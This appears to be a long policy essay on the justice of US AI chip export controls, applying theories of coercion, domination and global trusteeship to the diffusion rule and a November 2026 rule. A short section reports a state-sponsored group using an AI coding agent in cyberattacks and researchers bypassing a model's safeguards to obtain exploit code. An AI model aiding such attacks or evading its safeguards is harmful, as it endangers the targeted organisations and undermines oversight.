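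Deals are clearly worse for a government without a sovereign wealth fund. Kenya has little to offer that Washington would miss, and without a published rule it can't even complain that officials have misapplied one. It would have been better off under the diffusion rule, despite the cap, if BIS had followed the rule as published. The November 2026 rule falls between the two. Its licence requirements are public, but a country can't learn from BIS's summary what would put it on the list or take it off, so on the point that matters most to Pettit, the rule is not much better than a deal.

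Access through American cloud companies does not solve the problem either. A Thai university that rents computing power from one of them avoids the licence requirement, but it then depends on the company as well as on Washington. Pettit's ideal rules out domination by multinational corporations too. Competition between cloud companies would help, and so would Thai law, if Thailand could enforce it against them.

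### What the United States would have to do

The four philosophers would ask for different things, and they do not all have the same claimants in mind.

| Argument | What it would require for chip controls | Who could claim it |
|---|---|---|
| Abizadeh's | A say in making the rules, with more say for those who have more at stake | People whom the rules threaten, such as managers of foreign data centres |
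| Blake's | A good justification for each kind of order, but no equal share of chips | People under the orders |
| Forst's | Reasons that Washington would also accept from another government | Everyone subject to the rules |
| Pettit's | Published grounds for changing a country's status, and review by someone other than the officials who set it | Peoples, acting through governments that represent them |

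Abizadeh's demand is the most ambitious, but he made it more practical by allowing different people different amounts of say. In his border case, foreigners with little use for entry would get the least say, those who need entry to have adequate options would get much more, and citizens would perhaps get the most. He suggested several ways of arranging this, from global institutions to rights for foreigners to take part in another country's own procedures. The comment period on the November 2026 rule is a weak version of such rights, because Malaysians can submit comments but the rule already binds them. A joint committee of the United States and the five listed countries would come closer to what he suggested.

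Abizadeh's theory is less useful to a company that wants to know why BIS refused its application. In his 2010 reply to Miller, he considered a neighbour who keeps trying to get into someone's house. The law of trespass needs democratic justification, but the householder's individual decisions to keep the neighbour out do not. By the same reasoning, BIS would have to justify its licensing rules but not every refusal. It would still have to justify listing Malaysia, because it did so by changing the rules.

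Blake and Forst are more helpful on individual refusals. A company under an order can ask whether there is a good reason for it, and the honest way for BIS to show that there is one would be to tell the company what it is. An appeal follows less directly, and the best argument for it is that officials who judge their own reasons will usually find them good. Pettit's approach needs an outside reviewer for the same reason. Pettit also comes closest to supporting a path to upgrade, because BIS would lose some discretion if it had to improve a country's status once the country met published conditions.

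Pettit thought that only representative states could claim freedom from domination by others. Malaysia and Brazil have elected governments and could make the claim, but the rulers of the UAE could not, even though they got one of the best deals on offer. *The Domination of States* (2016) disputes this restriction. It seems hard on the people of an undemocratic country, who already live under one power they can't check and need protection from a second at least as much as people in a democracy do.

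### Whether all foreign policy would need justifying to everyone

Almost everything a large state does affects foreigners. If the United States had to justify every tariff, visa rule and arms sale to everyone in the world, it would get little done.

Defenders of the coercion argument have a fairly good answer, because Abizadeh deliberately held that a state owes a justification to the people it coerces, not to everyone it affects. When the US central bank raises interest rates, it may ruin a borrower in Kuala Lumpur, but it does not order her to do anything. The argument does cover sanctions through which the United States forbids foreign banks to deal with Iran, and it does not seem absurd that Washington should have to justify those.

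The difficulty is that Abizadeh's idea of being subject to coercion is very wide. He thought that a law against murder subjects everyone to coercion, including the many people who would never kill anybody. US law threatens anyone in the world who re-exports a controlled chip without a required licence, so by that reasoning it also subjects a farmer in Malawi who has never seen an H100 to coercion. Miller had made a similar point with the example of a Scottish landowner who threatens to have trespassers on his remote island shot. Most people will never want to go there, and Miller thought it strange to say that the threat invades their autonomy, but Abizadeh accepted that implication.

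He can accept it because the strength of people's claims varies with what they have at stake. The farmer's claim is tiny, and a public statement of the reasons for the rule would probably satisfy it. BIS already publishes something similar. The company in Johor can reasonably ask for more, including an explanation of why it needs a licence when its American-owned neighbour does not.

The domination argument is harder to limit to chip controls. The United States could impose tariffs on almost any small country, or refuse visas to its students, and the country could do little about it. If unchecked power is enough to create a duty to give reasons, that duty applies to a great many policies, and chip controls are probably not among the most pressing. A republican can reply that states should deal with the worst domination first, and that power over chips will matter more as more work comes to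 depend on them. That is reasonable, but it gives BIS little guidance on what to do this year. The coercion argument leaves out most people who lack chips, but it covers some to whom BIS should give reasons now, starting with those who already own chips and need Washington's permission to sell them.

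## The view that reasons are owed because foreign interests are at stake

Some legal scholars think a government whose decisions seriously affect people abroad has duties to them, even if it never tells them to do anything. They start from losses that the coercion argument barely addresses. That argument gives little support to a claim by a research institute in the Central African Republic that has no chips, because the US government gives it no orders. Yet the institute's staff may lose more from the controls than a data-centre owner in Johor who has to fill in a licence application.

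### States as neighbours in a tower block

In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), Eyal Benvenisti, a law professor at Tel Aviv University, wrote that people used to picture a sovereign state as a large estate, cut off from its neighbours by rivers or deserts. He thought it was now more like a small flat in a crowded tower block where 200 families live, with nowhere else to go. A family there can still decide how to live, but it can't reasonably ignore how its decisions affect the people next door.

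Benvenisti called states "trustees of humanity" (a trustee manages property for the benefit of others). He summarised his three grounds in *AJIL Symposium* (2013), an online discussion of the article. First, peoples have a right to govern themselves, which means less if foreign governments make many of the decisions that shape their lives. Second, all individuals have equal moral worth, so a government must justify treating foreigners differently. Third, the earth belongs to everyone, so a state must explain why it keeps part of it for itself.

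The last of these has little to do with chips, which people design and make. Self-government is more relevant. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (Queiroz 2026) reported that the November 2026 rule could affect both the Brazilian government's purchase of a supercomputer and private data centres that it had encouraged through its Redata programme. Brazilians can vote out the politicians who planned the supercomputer, but not the officials in Washington who will decide on the licence.

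Benvenisti drew modest duties from this. A government must take foreigners' interests into account and give the people it affects a voice. It must also accommodate those interests when it loses nothing by doing so, and accept some loss in a catastrophe. It may still put its own citizens first. The United States could therefore hear Brazil's case, weigh it honestly, and still deny it the chips.

Benvenisti argued that international law already contained such duties, for example in the right of foreign ships to pass through straits. The United States has similar control over the chip supply chain, since nearly every advanced chip depends on American technology at some point. But a ship's passage ends when it leaves the strait, while an exported chip may later be resold to China, so allowing the export can harm American interests.

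In *Trustees of Humanity* (2026), Benvenisti noted that the International Court of Justice had used the same phrase in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, and he argued that the opinion supported his theory in several respects. The court was discussing fairness between generations, though, which is a very different issue from chip licences.

Benvenisti thought giving people a say mattered more than distributing resources more fairly. In *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2015), he wrote that global taxes to help the poor would still treat them as objects rather than agents. He was more concerned with individuals who have little say over powerful foreign states and no way to escape their influence. If the US government alone decided what was good for Malawi and sent it free computing time, Malawians would be better off but would have no more say in its decisions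 than before.

### Whether equal worth is enough

Christopher McCrudden (2013), a human rights lawyer writing in *AJIL Symposium*, was sympathetic but unconvinced. He complained that Benvenisti hardly argued for equal moral worth and mostly cited philosophers who believed in it. He also didn't see how equal worth led to such a broad duty. Someone could accept equal worth and conclude only that states must not violate foreigners' human rights, which refusing to sell a chip normally doesn't do.

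A narrower argument avoids some of this trouble:

1. The interests of people abroad count for something, even if a government may give its own citizens' interests more weight.
2. A government making a decision that seriously affects people abroad should therefore give their interests some weight.
3. It will often misjudge those interests if it doesn't hear from the people concerned.
4. Outsiders can't tell whether it has weighed those interests unless it explains its decision.
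5. So it should normally hear from them and explain itself.

Few people would deny the first step. The third depends on the facts, since BIS could learn a good deal from trade statistics without consulting anyone. But BIS gave India and Luxembourg the same cap, which suggests that it hadn't carefully considered what either needed, and even a short consultation with the Indian government would probably have helped.

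McCrudden suggested basing duties to outsiders on self-interest, promises or membership of a shared community instead. Self-interest gives the United States good reason to listen to Malaysia, whose help it needs against smugglers, but much less reason to listen to the Central African Republic.

### Who gets left out

Officials listen to some foreigners much more than others. In *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance* (2014), Richard Stewart, a law professor at New York University, wrote that global regulators tend to favour powerful states and well-organised economic actors. They neglect weakly organised groups and vulnerable individuals, whom he called "the disregarded". He attributed this to deep-seated structural factors. In a later version, *Remedying Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance*, he described the regulators as specialised and "mission-oriented".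 An agency whose mission is to keep chips out of China will probably notice a smuggling ring long before it notices a shortage of computing time at a Thai hospital.

Stewart was writing about global bodies, but BIS is a national agency. If anything, BIS has less reason to look after foreigners, because it answers to an American president and Congress.

The end of the diffusion rule fits his account rather well. Kharon, which researches sanctions and trade risks, reported that Nvidia was the most notable AI company to speak out against the rule, and that BIS echoed the industry's criticisms when it announced the withdrawal. The withdrawal also lifted Malawi's cap, but probably because Nvidia and the Europeans had complained.

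The same thing could happen with the November 2026 rule. Morrison Foerster advised companies to consider raising their concerns with BIS directly, through trade associations, or in public comments. A large data-centre operator can pay a law firm to do all of this, but a researcher in Bangkok who can't get computing time may not know that BIS is accepting comments.

### Four requirements for a tier decision

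For a decision about a country's access to chips, these ideas suggest four requirements:

1. BIS tells the country before the decision takes effect, or straight afterwards if a warning would help smugglers.
2. The country can give evidence to officials who are still able to change the decision, and they answer it.
3. BIS states its grounds precisely enough for the country to dispute them or fix the problem.
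4. BIS looks for measures that would do less harm while protecting security about as well, and explains why it rejected them.

Notice and a chance to respond let foreigners be heard. Stated grounds help them check whether officials weighed their interests. Looking for less harmful measures applies Benvenisti's duty to accommodate foreign interests when the state loses nothing by doing so. An appeal to someone outside BIS would go further than a chance to respond, since the officials who made the decision could hear the response themselves.

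| | Diffusion rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | About four months before companies had to comply | Three days after public release |
| Chance to respond | Comments until the day compliance was due | Comments for 60 days after licences became necessary |
| Stated grounds | General reasons for choosing 18 partners | Risk of diversion, for all five countries |
| Less harmful measures | Small-purchase allowance and approved companies | Licences for five countries, with American-owned companies exempt |

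The diffusion rule gave companies good notice, with 120 days to comply and a year for a few of the conditions (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2025). The November 2026 rule mostly failed to give notice, apart from the 90 days it allowed data centres already serving Chinese companies. BIS can argue that a longer warning would have let smugglers stock up, but that doesn't explain why its press release named none of the five countries. A Thai official had to read the rule itself to find out that Thailand was on the list.

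Neither rule gave governments a proper chance to respond before BIS decided. In January 2025, BIS scheduled an online public briefing for two days after it issued the diffusion rule. It could answer questions there, but it had already chosen the tiers. Governments could still comment before anyone had to comply with that rule, but they had no such chance with the November 2026 rule. BIS could still partly make up for this by answering the five governments' comments and changing the rule where they are right.

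The reasons given for the November 2026 rule are slightly clearer. Malaysia at least knows that the concern is diversion, whereas Poland had to guess in 2025. But Malaysia still lacks the details it would need to dispute the finding or be sure it had fixed the problem.

Secrecy explains only part of this. The instructions for commenting on the November 2026 rule require a company that sends business secrets to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to also supply a public version without them and justify the omissions. BIS could handle its own evidence similarly by publishing a summary of its findings on Malaysia, giving the Malaysian government more detail in confidence, and explaining why it was withholding the rest.

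BIS made some effort to limit the harm in both rules. The diffusion rule spared small buyers, and the November 2026 rule spares most countries, but not small buyers in the countries it lists. A university in Bangkok that wants 100 H100s is asking for 1.58 million TPP, about 13% of what a data centre may rent to Chinese companies without a licence. Even if every chip were diverted, the loss would be small. A smuggler could set up many small buyers, but BIS could have kept the diffusion rule's safeguards against that.

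The exemption for American-owned companies is a harder case. BIS could extend it to Japanese companies that file the same reports, perhaps with little loss of security, but American cloud companies would then face more competition. If the business they lose counts as a cost, Benvenisti's minimal duty does not require BIS to extend the exemption. If it doesn't count, the duty interferes with ordinary economic policy much more than he seems to have intended. Either way, BIS should say whether the exemption is meant to protect security or American business.

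### When the government is part of the problem

Suppose a state-owned company in an authoritarian country applies for 5,000 H100s for its hospitals. US officials refuse the licence because they believe the police would use many of the chips to identify protesters. It seems odd to say that the officials owe the government an apology or a careful explanation.

The duties Benvenisti describes are owed mainly to individuals, so a government's claim has to come from the people it represents. He cites the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who wrote that international law recognises states as "trustees for the people committed to their care", and the international lawyer Anne Peters, who made a state's sovereignty abroad conditional on its respect for human rights at home. On this view, a government that jails protesters has no claim of its own to an explanation when it is denied AI chips that would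 help it find them.

People under an undemocratic government still have a claim to an explanation, and they may need it more than people in a democracy do, because their government is unlikely to tell them the truth about why a hospital has no chips. Pettit allowed only representative states to claim freedom from domination, but here the lack of elections does not count against the public. The simplest solution is for BIS to publish its reasons. Their government will read them too, but they are mainly for the public's benefit.

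Some people in that country would be safer because of the refusal. Benvenisti included people whom a policy helps as well as those it harms, so the protesters' interest in keeping the chips away from the police counts alongside the patients' interest in better hospitals. Officials who heard only from would-be buyers would get a distorted picture, so they should also ask exiles and human rights groups. They should look for ways to help the patients without helping the police, such as letting hospitals use a model running in an American data centre, whose owner could cut off anyone who misused it.

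Consulting these people can put them in danger. BIS asks commenters on its November 2026 rule to put their names in the titles of the files they submit. Its instructions explain how to protect business secrets, but a doctor who criticised her own government would need her name protected. Giving reasons could also be dangerous, because an informant might be arrested if BIS told the government exactly how it had learned of the police's plans. BIS can therefore owe a repressive government much less detail than it owes Singapore, in order to protect the people who are entitled to the reasons.

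Another risk is that officials will describe any refusal as protection. Benvenisti repeated C.S. Lewis's warning that a tyranny exercised sincerely for the good of its victims may be the most oppressive kind. Washington's record gives some reason for suspicion. BIS had cited human rights abuses as one ground for its controls on China, but in 2026 the government relaxed them for the H200 in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. Chinese dissidents could fairly question the government's concern for their rights.

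### Whether everyone is affected by everything

If a state owes duties to everyone its decisions affect, a huge number of people have claims. A Kenyan student may pay more for cloud computing because someone cancelled a data centre in Johor. McCrudden objected that Benvenisti's duty applied to every decision that might harm anyone abroad, and so would affect every area of government business. He asked whether it would even cover the British debate about leaving the European Convention on Human Rights, since that debate could encourage less democratic governments to defy the human rights court.

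Philosophers disagree about who should be included. Benvenisti contrasted Robert Goodin, who would include everyone a decision might affect, with Nancy Fraser, who would include everyone subject to the system of governance that sets the ground rules for their dealings. Goodin's principle covers the Kenyan student. Fraser's probably leaves her out but includes the university in Bangkok, because the export regulations set the terms on which it can buy chips. Fraser's principle comes close to covering just the people who seem to have a serious complaint, though it relies partly on the rule-maker's power and not only on the effects of its decisions.

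The better reply for chip controls is that BIS names the countries it restricts, such as Malaysia and Brazil, so it can hardly claim not to know whom its rules affect. It could apply all four requirements to those countries and give everyone else a public explanation. The Kenyan student would get very little from this, but her loss is small and BIS could not easily have foreseen it.

McCrudden also pointed out that the duty would apply to weak states as well as strong ones, so Haiti would owe consideration to Americans. But if the duty grows with a decision's effect on foreigners, nearly all of the burden falls on the United States. Very few of Haiti's decisions have much effect on Americans, while the United States includes Haiti in D:5 and so decides whether anyone there can buy an advanced chip.

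### A hearing for over a hundred governments

Even with that limit, the diffusion rule would have required BIS to hear from most of the world's countries. Counts of the capped countries vary, but Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number at about 120.

Opinio Juris' *Eyal Benvenisti’s World Is Already Here (Even in the United States)* (2013) discussed how the US government might carry out the duties Benvenisti describes. Federal agencies already have to study the environmental effects of many projects before going ahead, and they could write similar "international impact statements" on effects abroad. These would inform a decision without dictating it. The article expressed doubt that agencies would accept the extra work, especially in foreign policy and defence, which such procedures have historically not covered.

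The work seems manageable for chip controls. A two-hour meeting with each of 120 governments would take one official 240 hours, or six weeks. Checking their evidence would take longer, but many would have little to submit because most of their buyers would have fitted within the small-purchase allowance. BIS took 18 months to replace the diffusion rule and could have held all these meetings in that time without delaying anything urgent. For the November 2026 rule, there were only five governments to hear.

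BIS could save time by hearing some governments together, and this might also be fairer to them. Benvenisti noted that developing countries have more varied preferences than rich ones, which makes them easier for a powerful state to divide. In separate talks, Washington can offer Singapore an arrangement that weakens Malaysia's position. A joint meeting would make this harder, though Singapore might reasonably prefer to negotiate alone.

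The objection is therefore weak when applied to governments, but stronger when applied to the people Stewart was worried about, because BIS can't interview every hospital and university in 120 countries. BIS could publish a short notice in the main local languages and ask a few universities and medical associations what they need. That would miss many people, but it would clearly be better than hearing mostly from Nvidia.

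### A hearing without a vote

The most cynical objection is that officials will listen politely and then do what they had already planned. The European Commission's early objections to the diffusion rule, for example, did not get every EU member into Tier 1.

However, foreigners can influence American policy without voting. Opinio Juris noted that foreign companies and governments hire lobbyists in Washington, and that non-governmental organisations take up other foreigners' causes. On chips, allies and industry protested before BIS decided to drop the diffusion rule, and after a single meeting Singapore got an agreement to work out continued access.

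These examples are only mildly encouraging, because Europe and Nvidia had influence that came from the US government wanting to keep them happy, and Singapore is an important partner. A formal right to a hearing would matter most to countries without such advantages, but there is little evidence yet of what it would do for them. Non-governmental organisations may not take up these countries' cases, since they tend to choose causes they think they can win.

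A hearing could still help a weak country when officials have made a mistake or overlooked something. If BIS had confused two companies with similar names, a small country's trade ministry could point this out. If nobody at BIS had considered university purchases, a letter from the Thai government might be enough to get a small-buyer allowance. Having to answer in writing would also make a bad reason more embarrassing, because journalists and members of Congress could read it. But if officials are deliberately favouring American cloud companies, a Malaysian objection is unlikely to change their minds, however fairly they hear it.

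## The view that excluded countries need independence more than reasons

Suppose BIS gave Malaysia advance notice, a fair hearing and a detailed written explanation, and then refused the licences anyway. Malaysia would be just as short of chips as before and would still have to wait for Washington's next decision. Some people therefore think an excluded country should put its effort into getting computing power that Washington can't withhold. It could build its own, share some with its neighbours, or find a second supplier.

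Woodward and Rogoyski, who work on cyber security and AI at the University of Surrey, argued for a version of this view in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). They start from the need to defend computer networks. In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. The AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that over 18 months the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt.

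Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers to find and fix weaknesses, but most countries get these models from foreign companies, whose governments can cut off access. Attackers can still use ordinary commercial accounts or models they have downloaded. A country that loses access is then less able to defend itself against the same attacks, and an explanation for the cutoff does little to help.

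Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. Until 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Relying on American promises of continued access would have been much cheaper, but a later president might not have kept them.

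Some governments have said similar things. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. France had been in Tier 1 of the diffusion rule, so even a favoured country can have this worry. A year earlier, Egan (2025) noted in *Global Compute and National Security*, a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, that even close allies were calling for computing power from outside the United States.

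The five governments on the November 2026 list have mostly asked for continued access rather than independence. Singapore wants an arrangement for honest buyers, and Thailand has promised to watch its data centres more closely. After Washington put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist on 24 November, Malaysia's trade ministry asked its investment agency to tell data-centre operators not to host or serve any of them, Mustaffa reported. These governments may also want independence, but they don't act as though they expect it soon.

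### The order of June 2026

Woodward and Rogoyski rely heavily on a case involving AI models, not chips. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners working on cyber defence.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

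The government did not explain itself much better in public. Just Security, a law and policy site, noted that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

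The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July.

People disagree about how dangerous the problem was. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit them. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that this exposed unrestricted hacking abilities. Anthropic said that much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, though it had an interest in saying so. It then trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

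The episode supports Woodward and Rogoyski on speed, since foreign governments had no warning and no time to arrange a substitute. But Americans lost the models too, although Woodward and Rogoyski describe the episode as a withdrawal from users outside the United States. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argued that it was not a deliberate move against Europe, and that export control was probably the only legal tool available. This seems right, but a French hospital lost the model whatever the motive. Foreigners also waited longer for Mythos 5. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international partners.

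How the episode ended weakens the view that independence matters more than reasons. Anthropic got its models back quickly because it learned what the government was worried about and could fix it. Foreign governments that depended on the models would have gained from having their own backup, but also from a published reason and a place in Anthropic's talks with the government.

Chips are also harder to take away than models. If Washington stopped all sales to Malaysia, the chips already in Johor would keep running, and it would take a few years for them to become badly outdated. The June order is therefore a better warning for a country that rents AI over the internet than for one that owns its hardware.

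Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works, in reply to the possible objection that the order was an aberration. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) offers some support for this, reporting that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

### Who has the computing power

How badly a country needs independence depends on what it loses by being excluded. The coercion argument depends on this too, because Abizadeh and Miller both ask whether people keep an adequate range of options. One way to start assessing the loss is to look at how much computing power there is and who has it.

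Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips. Capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

Estimates of each country's share of AI computing power vary with the method. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart from the Japanese bank MUFG, credits its figures to Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* uses Epoch's list of 786 large clusters and adds up the peak speeds of the 482 with known location and performance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* instead estimates which companies own the chips, wherever the chips are.

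| Source | What it measures | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUFG | Leading-edge computing power, 2025–26 | 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| Visuals for Humans | Peak speed of located clusters, up to 2025 | 77.6% | 10.8% | 11.6% |
| Epoch AI | Chips by owner, end of 2025 | 71% for five cloud companies alone | Just over 5% | About 24%, including other American companies |

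The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI found that their share had risen from 63% in early 2024. None of these methods works very well for a country like Malaysia. An American company's data centre in Johor counts as Malaysian when sorted by location and as American when sorted by owner. The list of clusters also omits any that their owners keep secret.

Still, by all the estimates, countries other than the United States and China have little AI computing capacity. If their share is about 10%, they have 1.7 million H100-equivalents between them. The diffusion rule's national cap of about 50,000 H100s would have been 0.3% of the world total at the end of 2025. If capacity kept growing at the same rate, the cap would fall to about 0.03% of the total by the end of 2027.

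### What the limits cost Malaysia

Malaysia has the most at stake, and electricity use gives a rough idea of how much the national cap would have allowed there. Woodward and Rogoyski put the demand of a 100,000-chip cluster at 130 to 180 megawatts, so the 50,000 chips allowed under the cap would have used 65 to 90 megawatts. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) puts the capacity of Malaysia's data centres at about 1,400 megawatts. The capped chips would have used only about 5% or 6% of that, though many of the existing buildings do ordinary computing that needs no controlled chips.

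Malaysia has also approved far more data-centre capacity than it has built. Mustaffa puts the maximum demand of its 117 projects at about 23,500 megawatts. Most of what the country could lose by being excluded is therefore in data centres that haven't been built.

But American companies could have gone well beyond the cap. Each approved company could have put up to 7% of its computing power in Malaysia. For the five largest cloud companies, using the figures for the end of 2025, that comes to:

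17.1 million × 71% × 7% ≈ 850,000 H100-equivalents

This is 17 times the national cap and would need 1,100 to 1,500 megawatts, about the current capacity of all Malaysia's data centres. The companies probably would not all have reached the limit in one country, because they could put only 25% of their computing power outside Tier 1. Even so, the diffusion rule would have restricted what Malaysians could own much more than how much computing took place in Malaysia.

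That is close to the worst outcome for a country that wants independence. In *Silent Saboteurs*, Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) inferred that one aim of the rule was to lock other countries into American AI infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative.

The November 2026 rule has no cap, so estimates of its cost have to come from how the market reacted. Teoh reported industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, though the true share is uncertain because Malaysia doesn't make data centres disclose their end users. Bankers said that about half of the financing deals for upcoming projects had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months. YTL Power, whose data-centre arm is one of Nvidia's partners, lost RM5.5 billion, an eighth of its market value, in a week.

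All of this happened before BIS released the rule. Investors were also worried about YTL's exposure to Megaspeed, the company suspected of passing chips to China, so the rule didn't cause the whole loss. The lenders were waiting for Washington to clarify its position. A strict rule with clear conditions might have restarted many of those deals, which is a good argument for giving reasons, even on purely commercial grounds.

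The longer-term loss could be large. Data centres rose from 0.4% of Malaysia's approved investment in 2021 to 43.9% in the first half of 2026. If Mustaffa's former project manager is right about losing up to half of signed capacity, and the same share applies to the RM123.5 billion approved in the first nine months of 2026, up to about RM62 billion is at risk. That is a guess based on one unnamed person's opinion, and it overstates the loss to Malaysians because much of the money would have gone abroad to pay for chips and some speculative projects would have failed anyway.

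Less has been published about the other four countries. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) predicted higher costs for Thai data centres and an advantage for American cloud companies.

### What a country can still rent or download

A data-centre owner in Johor may lose a business, but a Malaysian hospital that just wants to use AI may be barely affected, because it can rent computing power from an American-owned data centre or use a model over the internet.

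An excluded country can also run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released one called Kimi K3 and recommended running it on at least 64 AI chips. With 64 chips per copy, a country with 50,000 chips could run about 780 copies.

British and American government testers compared Kimi K3's hacking ability with that of the leading closed models. On a simulated company network that took 32 steps to break into, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, and the best closed models did so six or seven times. A defender relying on Kimi K3 would be at a real disadvantage against an attacker with a better model. But Woodward and Rogoyski point out that much defensive work, such as sorting through logs and deciding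 which software to patch first, doesn't need the best model.

Chips a country already owns also become more useful over time. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months as methods improve. After two years, 50,000 H100s could do what once took 400,000. The country would still trail the leaders, who benefit from the same methods and keep buying chips, but it could do more for its own hospitals and schools each year.

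CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that one attraction of open-source AI is that no country can suddenly ban its use. That holds for copies people have already downloaded, which nobody can recall, but China could stop its companies from publishing new ones. In July 2026 there were also reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models, and companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta published a defence of open models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep copies of open models at home, along with enough chips to run them.

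Most people in the five listed countries seem to have adequate options for now, which weakens the claim that the controls coerce them by leaving them without any. This is less clear for operators who built for Chinese customers, or for researchers who want to train a leading model of their own. Renting chips from an American company also does not make a country any more independent of the United States.

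### Whether China can supply the chips

China is the obvious second supplier, because the other big designers of AI chips, such as AMD, Google and Amazon, are American. Public figures on how many AI chips China exported in 2026 are hard to find, so its capacity has to be judged indirectly.

China probably doesn't have many chips to spare. If Chinese companies owned 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, they had the equivalent of about 855,000 H100s, including chips bought from Nvidia and AMD. A tenth of that would have been about 85,000, less than the diffusion rule's combined caps for two countries. Stanford HAI described Huawei's share of world computing power as small but growing. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* listed a new report on a Huawei data centre and what it reveals about "China's compute gap". Chinese companies also rent a lot of computing power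 in Malaysia, which they would have less reason to do if they had plenty of chips at home.

The shortage comes partly from the controls on chipmaking machines. Goujon and colleagues explained in early 2025 that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had to make Huawei's AI chips with older equipment. The share of usable chips had reportedly risen from 20% to 40% in a year. Huawei also depended on advanced memory from South Korea, which the United States restricted in December 2024, after Huawei had had months to stockpile it. Output may have grown a lot since then, and Beijing could export some chips for political reasons even while Chinese companies are short of them.

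CEPA describes Chinese chips as cheap, but BIS has warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risks breaking US law, so a buyer that saves money on them could lose its American suppliers. China also has its own export controls.

A country with two unreliable suppliers is usually safer than a country with one, because it would lose access only if both refused to sell. This is probably the best argument for buying Chinese chips. But Washington often makes buyers choose between the two. The UAE had to accept limits on its cooperation with China to get American chips, so it couldn't keep China as a full alternative.

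### Which countries could go elsewhere

Countries that the United States already denies chips have the least to lose by turning to China. Russia could pay for Chinese chips if China would sell them. The Central African Republic could not afford many, but a few dozen donated chips might help its researchers a lot.

Malaysia would find it much harder. The United States was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion in approved projects, compared with RM38 billion from China. Malaysia also exports a great deal to the United States, and BIS has threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Chinese chips would have to be very good to be worth that risk. Singapore and Thailand have similar reasons to be careful.

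Brazil may have more room to bargain. Egan recommended that Washington offer Brazil and India tailored partnerships to bring them closer to the United States. A country that Washington is trying to win over can use the possibility of buying Chinese chips to get better terms, even if it never buys any.

The Gulf states can afford to buy elsewhere, but they want more chips than other suppliers could provide. Under its agreement, the UAE was expected to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Even if each chip were only as powerful as an H100, one year's imports would equal more than half of the AI computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

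The EU has the best long-term prospects, since its members can pool their money. It hopes to raise €200 billion for AI, part of which would fund four or five large sites with about 100,000 chips each. But it will import the chips, and the sites together would have fewer than the 550,000 at one American company's Colossus 2 data centre. The EU does have bargaining power, because the Dutch company ASML leads the world in the machines used to make advanced chips. The EU could probably make a cut-off very expensive for the United States long before it could manage without American chips.

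So no excluded country is likely to replace American chips on a large scale in the next few years, though some could meet modest needs with Chinese ones.

### Partial independence

Critics of this view usually object that full independence is out of reach for nearly every country, and Woodward and Rogoyski agree that it is. A 100,000-chip cluster costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and the cost of a leading model's final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. They cite CNAS's finding that the 50 top-ranked models all come from the United States or China. About 70% of the national AI projects that CNAS tracked had a foreign partner, usually an American one. Countries that built their own data centres to escape American cloud companies often filled them with American chips.

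Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend several cheaper kinds of protection, which a country can combine:

- data centres under national control that can run open-weight or licensed models for the government and essential services, for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars
- open-weight models adapted to local languages and needs, for less than $10 million each
- people who can test and operate these systems, for tens of millions a year
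- legal control over the data that goes into them

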